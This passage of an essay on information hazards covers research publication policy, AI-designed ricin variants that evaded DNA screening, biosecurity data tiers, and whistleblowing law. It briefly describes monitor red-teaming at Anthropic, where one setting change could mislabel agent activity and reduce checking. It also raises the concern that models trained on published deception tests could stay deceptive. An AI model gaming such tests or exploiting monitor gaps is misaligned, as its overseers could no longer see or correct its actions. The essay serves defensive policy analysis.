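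Hobbhahn and Chan were only slightly reassured that interpretability research had done almost no harm so far. If researchers understood a network well enough to detect deception, they would probably also understand it well enough to improve it, so the lack of harm may only mean that interpretability wasn't yet good enough for either. Most findings have little effect and a few have a very large one, so five harmless publications are poor evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless. They also warned that if every test for deception were published, developers might train their models to pass the tests, and the models could still be deceptive in ways that nobody had thought to test.

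They recommended that researchers match the audience to the finding. Researchers could widely publish routine results, such as another example of a known kind of circuit, but should first show a fundamental insight to a few trusted people, and only then consider a specialist forum, a preprint or a conference.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* went further and concluded that most good interpretability research should not be published, because there are less risky ways to share it. One commenter shared the worry behind the strict view, that capability research is easier and has more people, and so thought interpretability research was harmful overall. This commenter preferred narrow work on what models value, such as activation additions, which steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal signals.

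Another commenter replied that capability research may be easy precisely because there are many ways to make progress, in which case one more adds little. If alignment researchers have hardly any workable approach, a single new one could be worth a great deal to them. They also pointed out that narrow research helps with problems people already know about, while broad research may reveal ones they don't. Someone else thought that barriers to sharing would be toxic for a young academic field, and that drawing capability researchers into interpretability was a gain in itself.

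Supporters of interpretability sometimes unintentionally strengthen the case for caution. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field partly by arguing that studying attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements" in models. If so, H3 was not an isolated case. Still, the case for publishing most of this work seems stronger, because a typical finding is far from a usable design and the field needs outside criticism. The case for publishing is weaker when a result comes with a measured saving in computation, because a competitor can use it without much more research.

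Leaving code or data out of Anthropic's paper on induction heads would not have made it safer. The dangerous part, if there was one, was the scientific content itself, the claim that recalling earlier tokens matters.

### Conjecture's rules and Anthropic's

In 2022, Conjecture published its internal policy on information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, so that outsiders could hold it to the rules and other groups could copy or improve them. The policy's examples include code, techniques and theories that make training faster. They also include the fact that Conjecture uses, or is merely interested in, a published technique, because revealing this would draw attention to the technique.

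Every project has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move to the next, more open level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Every member of the project and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation | Every member agrees, as does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone, though staff should still use discretion | – |

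The project's leader and an "infohazard coordinator" assigned the level together. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, who had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Work that could conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret. Adding someone to a secret project required a discussion with its leader and a chance for every member to object, and the coordinator made the final decision.

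Conjecture's policy limits knowledge of its secrets to people who need it, because small risks of a leak add up. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. Conjecture punishes a deliberate leak with dismissal, including for senior staff. It also acknowledges in the policy that secrecy is a strain, especially when most of an employee's friends are colleagues, and that a lonely employee is more likely to talk.

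Conjecture's policy doesn't cover reputational harm or spies, whom Conjecture planned to address in separate security rules, and it didn't apply to conversations held before its adoption. A biological finding would fall outside it unless it also bore on AGI. The policy sets no date by which someone must ask whether a secret still needs keeping. Navaie's committee has to justify each restriction, whereas Conjecture puts the burden of proof on someone who wants to make an existing project secret, but not on someone who asks for a new project to start as secret. One unwilling member of a project can block its release. When the policy was published, Conjecture was still recruiting the outsiders who were supposed to approve public releases. Staff should admit to having secrets if someone asks directly, which is in some tension with the attached advice, which suggests that they usually avoid implying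 that secrets exist.

Anthropic, whose researchers wrote the induction-heads paper, has said much less. It does not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of acceleration, and it sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. When asked how it might draw a more cautious line, Anthropic said it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what it considers safe to publish.

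Anthropic's test is better because it considers the benefit of publishing as well as the danger. But Conjecture's policy is easier to check, since an employee or a partner could tell whether Leahy had followed it. Outsiders can't tell how often Anthropic's review stops anything, or who conducts it. Anthropic could publish the number of papers it has reviewed and delayed without revealing their contents.

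### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

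The feared harms therefore did not appear on any visible scale during those nine months. This doesn't show that the caution was pointless. The delay may have given people time to prepare, some misuse may have escaped notice, and the model may have been too weak to be useful to criminals. But OpenAI's control was brief, because in August two young computer scientists from Brown University released their own version of the full-sized model.

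OpenAI withheld the weights, which a spammer would have needed, but published the recipe. The paper released with the February announcement explained that a larger transformer, trained on more text from the web, could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. A rival laboratory could learn more from that finding than from the weights. The staged release therefore did almost nothing as a precaution against competitors, though they were not the people OpenAI said it was worried about.

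### When the user is a legitimate competitor

The likely user of a capability recipe is another AI company or a university group, acting legally and often with good intentions. This makes graded disclosure harder than for most other hazards. An identity check can keep strangers away from dangerous data, but a rival's engineer has excellent credentials and an honest reason for asking. Reviewers may also disagree about whether helping the rival is harmful. Members of a biosecurity panel all want to prevent a pandemic, but many AI researchers think faster progress is good, and some would be pleased if a more careful laboratory caught up.

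A competitor can often get a similar recipe elsewhere. With *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA published a model's weights, training recipe and code, and most of its data. It reported that the model generated text 3.3 times as fast as a comparable Qwen model and 2.2 times as fast as one of OpenAI's open models on the same chip. Withholding a safety finding achieves little if the finding would only help someone build what NVIDIA already gives away. But NVIDIA is unusual because it sells chips and so gains when other companies train models. A company that sells access to its own model has more reason to keep its methods private. Open releases show the minimum that competitors can obtain, but not how far ahead the best unpublished methods are, and how much a leak would matter depends on that gap.

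A recipe stays hazardous until others find it or something better replaces it. This can take years. Designers were still using recall tests in 2025, three years after H3. AI systems that do research may shorten the period by making it easier to write code and try ideas, though they do less to reduce the cost of computation. If so, results that required many expensive training runs will stay valuable longer than those that mainly took cleverness. Publication could still do harm even if rediscovery is faster, because a laboratory running many capable AI researchers could use a published idea within days, and the laboratory already in front would gain the largest head start.

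The decision whether to publish usually falls to the researcher who made the finding, who gains from publishing, or to an employer, who may gain from secrecy. Hobbhahn and Chan advise anyone unsure to ask someone more senior. They also think newcomers worry too much, since an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to do much harm. For a finding with a measured gain in speed or cost, it would be better to consult at least one person outside the organisation who has nothing to gain from the answer. That person should consider how much the finding helps safety, how soon others would reach it, and whether the safety benefit requires publishing the part that makes models cheaper or stronger.

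## Biosecurity knowledge: what to restrict and who decides

People working on AI safety treat biosecurity knowledge more strictly than any other kind, mainly because the possible harm is so large. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and a virus as deadly as the 1918 influenza could kill far more. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), made this comparison in a Microsoft Research podcast. A small group with some skill might also be able to misuse biological knowledge, whereas a competitor needs a large budget to profit from a capability recipe. Some terrorist groups have wanted biological weapons. Finally, nobody can take back a published sequence. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* gives this as the reason to restrict the riskiest data early, since a later rule can't reach copies that people have already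 downloaded.

Biological information harms nobody until someone uses it to make a physical protein, virus or microbe. Alexanian considers this step a good place for safeguards. Scientists usually order custom DNA from specialist companies, which check both the customer and the requested sequence. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, many of them fierce competitors, work out shared screening practices through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

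### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether free AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure but got past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order determines its shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Screening software mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it could miss an unfamiliar sequence that a design tool had proposed for the same shape.

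Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer, then asked DNA companies to screen them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names two companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, while The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* says there were four. Both report that the variants got through. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested it on 10,000 of the variants, and it caught almost none.

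Horvitz took a paper on the results to the workshop, where a White House biosecurity official advised him not to distribute it. The team then followed a practice from computer security: they told the people who could fix the flaw and kept it from everyone else until it was fixed. They decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. This is a sensible use of counterfactual availability, because telling such a person gives away very little.

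According to Wittmann, all the major screening platforms could put a first patch in place within a week or two. To find out whether the patches worked for anything besides ricin, the team extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins). They predicted the structures of about 70,000 variants and scored each one on how realistic it looked and how closely its shape matched the original. The patched software caught many more of the variants that scored well on both, which were the ones most likely to function.

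Around July 2024, the team told the consortium's members about the flaw and where to get the updated software. They released a preprint that December. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the full study in *Science* in October 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

Nobody knows how many of the variants would have been poisonous, because the team never made any of them. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of synthetic biology at Newcastle University, took the risk seriously but pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning a design into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The study is good evidence of a gap in screening, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have exploited it. In *The limits of sequence-based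 biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) reported that the patched software largely held up under harder tests, though they expect better design tools to make it less effective.

### Why publication took so much longer than the fix

The team wrote the first paper within a month and extended it within two. They then spent 18 months to two years deciding what to publish. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave them contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that people could reproduce the work and build defences. Others thought the possible consequences were so bad that nobody should ever share this information.

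The team withheld the most sensitive details and submitted the paper to *Science*. According to The Tech, the journal rejected this first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz gave a milder account in the podcast, saying that the reviewers asked for some of the details the team had left out. The reviewers had a fair point, since a methods section should normally let readers reproduce the work, but the team was trying to prevent this because an attacker would want to reproduce it too.

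Their solution was tiered access. For each piece of information, they asked whether publishing it would help an attacker who could otherwise set up the same free tools alone. Often it wouldn't, and the paper in *Science* contains a lot of information that the preprint left out. They kept back three things, which IBBIS now holds in separate tiers:

- the rewritten protein sequences, which might save an attacker some work;
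- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught, which might save more;
- the code for the whole process, which might help a great deal.

A researcher who wants any of this material applies to IBBIS and states their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. Alexanian said the process is mainly a search for reasons to refuse people, so anyone with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should usually succeed. Someone without an institution can explain why. If IBBIS refuses a request, it gives its reasons and invites the applicant to dispute them.

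Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and that another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. The project also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work indefinitely. Horvitz believes the arrangement is the first in which a leading journal has formally accepted tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

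This seems better than either extreme that experts recommended to the team, because it lets other scientists check the work without letting a stranger download a finished tool kit. The data also made the warning more persuasive. Alexanian said some scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found the work much more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, many of which contained little data.

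The arrangement is weakest on independence. Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, works for IBBIS, so a critic who suspects the paper is wrong must ask an author's employer for the evidence and must appeal to the same organisation if it refuses. IBBIS could have people who took no part in the refusal review the dispute, as Navaie proposes, without making anything sensitive public.

The long delay probably did little harm to security, because the DNA companies had their patches well before the paper came out. But it did slow other researchers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the consortium, would like someone to repeat the study every six months, since the design tools it used were already two years old when it was published. If each repeat took as long to publish as the first study, three or four later ones would be finished before it came out. Wittmann hopes other teams can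 now copy the arrangement and avoid most of the delay.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

IBBIS controls the data from one project. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose rules for new pathogen data in general. They worry less about someone reading the data than about someone using it to train an AI model. Some biological models work much like chatbots but learn from DNA or proteins instead of text. A model that had learned what makes a virus spread might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

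The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, based on what a model could learn from the data. They are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What an AI model might learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
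| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and medicines | Verified users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who have passed screening in advance |

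The technical controls also become stricter at each level. A provider of BDL-1 data would record who used it and limit how much each person could download. At BDL-2, the provider would add hidden marks to help trace a leaked copy. At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system where they run their own code. The data stays in the system, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records.

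Some of these tools need more work. Hidden marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to keep data masked throughout a research project. Existing secure environments also haven't had to support very large AI training runs. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the secure environment. The American health programme All of Us already has a similar rule, which lets researchers build a model in its online workspace but not take it away. Such a rule would seriously restrict anyone who wants to publish an open model.

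More than 100 researchers at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. Axios reported this as support for the new framework from Bloomfield and colleagues, but they claim only that the researchers supported controls in general. Their framework is one attempt to specify the details.

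### What biological models lose without viral data

Some developers have already voluntarily left viral data out of their models, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite two cases. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and the model did badly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people.

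Further training can reverse the effect of leaving out viral data. Several of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses. It became better at predicting human viral sequences it hadn't seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving out viral data therefore gives only limited protection if the model is open and the data is still online. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, another co-author, made this argument to Axios. She thinks that legitimate researchers should have the data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

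This is a good argument for controlling data at its source, but it doesn't support every part of the proposal. The tests measured how well models predict things about viruses, which is still some way from designing a virus that works. The experiments used plain sequences, which are mostly at BDL-1. Bloomfield and colleagues reserve their strictest levels for *functional* data, which records what a virus does as well as its sequence. They assume that such data is particularly dangerous because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genome alone. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do this for more dangerous traits, the strictest controls would be on the wrong data, and the useful sequences would mostly be public already. An experiment could test the assumption directly by adding functional data to one copy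 of a model and only sequences to another, although its results would need careful handling.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is more sceptical, concluding that nobody can identify in advance which data points teach a model to make a dangerous prediction. The same data may help one scientist predict that a virus will become more harmful and another confirm that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. To be safe, developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would make their models much less useful. The National Academies instead want the US government to treat biological data as a strategic asset and make more of it public.

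Part of this objection doesn't apply to the BDL proposal, which would let approved researchers train on restricted data. The difficulty of identifying risky data still matters, because someone has to assign each dataset to a level. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether controls on data from human pathogens would be enough or would need to extend to other biological data. She suggests concentrating on the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years, which avoids the hopeless task of recalling old ones.

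NTI's *A framework for managed access to biological AI tools* also proposes tiers for the AI tools themselves. Access would depend on how risky a tool is, and the framework aims to keep access fair for scientists everywhere. A developer who runs a tool online can watch for misuse and keep its safeguards in place, which is impossible after releasing the weights. Managing access to tools would be more useful than restricting data if models can learn dangerous skills from data that is already public.

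### Whether data controls would have slowed the response to COVID-19

On 10 January 2020, scientists openly shared the first genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Within weeks, researchers around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech had begun using such data to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization didn't declare a pandemic until March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, argues that much of this early work might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

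Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. In their shorter article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), they suggest that expert panels could make such exceptions. The blog post's author replies that a panel would have had to act in January 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread and perhaps before the panel had met. The author admires the framework and sees this as a problem with putting it into practice.

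A government could probably fix this problem by making the exception automatic, so that the restrictions lapse as soon as a health authority reports an outbreak of a new human virus. A panel would meet afterwards to decide whether to restore them for later data. Vaccine designers would lose no time, but anything published in the meantime would stay public permanently, including data on a virus that soon died out. That drawback is probably worth accepting, because a delay during a real pandemic would lead to many deaths, whereas the harm from any one early dataset is uncertain.

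### How much a chatbot helps a novice

Much of the concern about AI and biological weapons is that chatbots might guide a beginner through laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people, published in February 2026. Of the participants with help from AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

The trial gives sceptics some support, because a trial of this size would have shown it if mid-2025 models had been able to turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But the percentages amount to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the groups differed by a single success. A rough calculation puts the uplift anywhere between minus 9 and plus 6 percentage points, and an uplift of 6 points would nearly double the success rate of people working without AI. Hong and colleagues' estimate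 of the uplift for each step of the work also had a wide interval.

The trial can't show how much 2026 models help, because the models it used were more than a year old by October 2026 and AI has improved a great deal since. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by then, so it is unclear whether the result still holds. Hands-on skill may remain the main obstacle, in which case better advice would make little difference. Or newer models may be much better at working out why an experiment failed, which is the kind of help a beginner needs most. The trial therefore doesn't prove that current chatbots are safe, and the improvement in models isn't enough reason to assume a large uplift.

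The trial also leaves out skilled people. Someone who can already run protein design software is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". The rewritten ricin sequences would be useless to most beginners but could save such a person weeks of work. A trial that finds no benefit for beginners is therefore a reason to worry less about general laboratory advice from chatbots, but it has little bearing on what IBBIS should release.

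### The complaint about secrecy

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, complain that secrecy has damaged their work on biosecurity. Senior specialists disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they can't easily explain their decisions without revealing the information they want to protect. Newcomers learn to defer to them and tend to focus on a short list of projects that everyone regards as safe to mention, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

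Outsiders have even less chance of checking these priorities. Suppose a group wants governments to stockpile powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population. At $500 each, 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion before storage, and they would last only about five years. A government would reasonably ask what kind of pathogen could justify this, and why ordinary protective equipment wouldn't be enough. Those are the questions specialists are most reluctant to answer in public. Officials and academics who hear only the request can't check the evidence behind it, and may suspect that it is poor.

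A grantmaker in the field replied that information hazards are only one reason for the silence. Writing things up takes time, and organisations also worry about their donors and public image. These obstacles are easier to remove than the hazard. Specialists could also say much more about subjects that carry little risk, such as how best to maintain the international norm against biological weapons. Others have suggested a written guide to what is sensitive, an experienced person newcomers could ask for advice, and a closed forum for discussion.

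The reply concedes much of the complaint. If some of the silence is due to donors or lack of time, people who blame information hazards for it are using the danger as an excuse, perhaps without meaning to. The suggested remedies would mostly help people already in the field. For outsiders, a funder could show its private reasoning to a few qualified sceptics and let them publish whether they agree with its priorities, which they could do without describing any pathogens. This would also test the reasoning better than asking colleagues who share the same assumptions.

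### Who should decide, and for how long

For now, the developers of biological models make many of the decisions about viral data. Pannu told Axios that they have to make their best guess, because there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

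Most of these features address problems with older US rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biological research and writes many of the rules for it, but leaves much of the enforcement to the institutions it funds. Its committees can take months to decide who may use genetic data, and appeals are unlikely to succeed. Many of the rules apply only to people with government grants, so a private laboratory can ignore them. An independent board with deadlines and authority over everyone would be a clear improvement if it had enough staff to meet them.

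The definitions need more work before a board could use them. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policy as too vague because it asks scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. They use the same phrase in their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4, which cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They recognise that the board would have to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, the scientist who makes the first classification has a lot of freedom and, as Lewis and colleagues observed, good career reasons to prefer openness.

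Decisions also need review, because the hazard changes. The sequences in the Paraphrase Project became less dangerous once companies had installed the patches, and IBBIS can release them if the risk falls far enough. Pathogen data may become more dangerous as AI models get better at learning from it. Since a board can't recall data that people have copied, it should be cautious with the small amount of new data at the top two levels. That doesn't justify restricting ordinary sequences, which scientists use constantly and can often find elsewhere.

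Even a well-run American board couldn't stop a foreign laboratory from publishing the same kind of data, so Bloomfield and colleagues think every country with major biological laboratories would eventually need similar rules. Governments can meanwhile do more about the physical step of obtaining DNA. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders, but by October 2025 the government was rewriting the framework. Wittmann also prefers controls on the whole system to controls on individual models, because a design tool can't reliably distinguish harmful proteins from useful ones. Screening can catch a dangerous order even when the customer found the information in public, so it is the better investment where the data has already spread.

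## Confidential commercial information: duties to the company and to the public

A company owns its confidential information and can normally decide who hears it, whereas nobody owns the knowledge of what makes a virus spread, so people argue about who should control it. Employees and outside testers usually promise to keep the company's information secret, but the same promise may cover both a launch date and a report that the company's safeguards don't work.

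### What companies keep secret

The table separates the harm that publicity would do from the harm that secrecy may do.

| Secret | Harm if it comes out | Harm if it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Rivals save time and money; a strong capability recipe could also endanger the public | Outsiders can't tell whether the training rewards bad behaviour |
| Unreleased models and launch dates | The company loses some of its lead | Nobody outside can examine a model that staff may already be using |
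| Finances | The company loses bargaining power | Little, except to investors |
| Customers' data | Customers lose their privacy | Usually none |
| Embarrassing findings | The company loses business or faces lawsuits; details may help an attacker | People rely on safeguards that don't work |

The company doesn't really have the right to give away its customers' data, and a tester with a good cause has no more right to do so. A leak about finances or launch dates costs the company money but endangers nobody directly. A leaked date could still do some harm if a rival cut its own testing short to launch first.

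Both the company and the public may have an interest in keeping training methods secret. But a tester can often check a method without learning all of its details. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest giving testers a random sample of the exercises on which a model trains, to see whether a model could earn rewards by cheating. They cite the testing organisation Apollo Research's view that such material is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk.

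Embarrassing findings are the hardest to handle. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent one of its staff to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity and make the monitors much less likely to check it. Describing such a flaw publicly before it is fixed could help an attacker. After a fix, the harm from publicity is mainly some embarrassment for the company, but publicity may also prompt other developers to look for the same flaw.

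### What binds the person who knows

An employee usually signs a contract with a confidentiality clause that outlasts the job. An outside tester signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) limiting what they may repeat. Trade-secret law applies in addition to any contract. Broadly, it protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method easily fits that description, but the bare fact that a safeguard failed fits it less well, since a competitor couldn't build anything with it.

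Testers who work inside a company may accept further limits. Charnock and colleagues list company-managed laptops, supervised access, checks on notes that leave the building, and a cooling-off period before a tester may join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Under strict enough rules, a tester could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who can join a rival immediately.

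A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when the critic reveals nothing secret. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to accept such a clause, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. On 18 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "embarrassed" by the equity provision and that the company would change it, according to TechRepublic. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reports that OpenAI later said it had reversed the policy.

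### The case that confidentiality hides risk

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. They said the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. In their view, until governments could supervise the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising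 concerns with anyone except the company. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. not to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding equity or other earned benefits;
2. to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
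3. to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against someone who makes confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

The signatories conceded that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. They did not ask for a right to publish training methods. The fourth principle is still a large request, because an employee would often judge whether the other routes had failed.

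OpenAI had by then set up an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, but The Decoder noted that Altman sat on the committee. Hammond, in *The Open Letter*, thought the letter's emphasis on legal protection distracted from the ethical and social effects of AI. This criticism seems unfair, since the letter was about who may speak, and the public can't discuss effects that only insiders know about.

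### What California's law changed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits what an AI company can require its staff to keep confidential. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to any *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

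A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a *covered employee* from making certain disclosures, and may not retaliate against one who makes them. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The activities don't have to be illegal, which addresses one of the complaints in the 2024 letter.

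The definition of a catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage. The definition also excludes risk from information that a model gives out if much the same information is public elsewhere.

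Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, the general public or the independent organisation that the letter's signatories wanted. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. It must share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter, but not with anyone accused in the report concerned. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to retaliation, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

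SB 53 gives less protection to people who aren't covered employees, such as an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents. She can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of its own rules. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so she could report that it had skipped a test it promised to run. She would have a weaker case if the company had done something dangerous that broke no law or promise.

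An outside tester is in a worse position. SB 53's definition of a covered employee doesn't specify the employer, but the surrounding duties, such as posting notices in the developer's workplaces, suggest it means the developer's own staff. A tester who works for another organisation would therefore be unwise to rely on it. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend that testing agreements preserve whistleblowing rights and exempt whistleblowing from confidentiality. The law also doesn't mention former employees, although they made up eight of the letter's thirteen signatories.

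The act also lets a developer redact the safety documents it must publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company can therefore decline to explain how its monitoring works, but it can't claim that the monitoring controls a catastrophic risk when it knows otherwise. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company with a lot to hide.

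In *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, Booth (2025) connects the protections to concerns raised by employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channels and the duty to tell employees their rights, but judges the protections inadequate overall. The law seems to work best for a safety specialist who is still employed and has evidence of an enormous danger. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for defence work.

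### The case for earning a company's trust

An employee who wants to warn people already has the information, but an outside tester must persuade the company to share it. Most testing of advanced AI is voluntary, so a company that expects testers to reveal its methods can turn them away. The risk of disclosure is greatest in an *embedded assessment*, where outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They may overhear conversations or pick up an engineer's unwritten knowledge of how to improve a model, and the company cannot redact this from their memories.

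Testers can also create legal trouble for an honest company. Charnock and colleagues mention that an American court ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. An AI company that invites testers in may similarly produce evidence for its opponents, while one that refuses is safer from lawsuits. If cooperating brings only bad publicity, the most careful companies may stop volunteering.

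Confidential access can reduce danger even if the public hears little about it. While working at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some of the AI agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. For a separate review, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Neither would have been possible if Anthropic had thought METR would publish whatever it saw.

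This is a strong argument for protecting methods, customers' data and unfixed flaws, but a much weaker one for letting a company suppress bad news. A company that admits testers only if it can suppress their findings may still make its systems safer, but it is getting private advice and shouldn't present the arrangement to the public as proof that its systems are safe. The two positions can often be reconciled, because a report can often state a finding without revealing the secret behind it. For example, a rival learns nothing about how to train a model from reading that a monitor misses a tenth of what it should catch.

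### Four ways to publish a review

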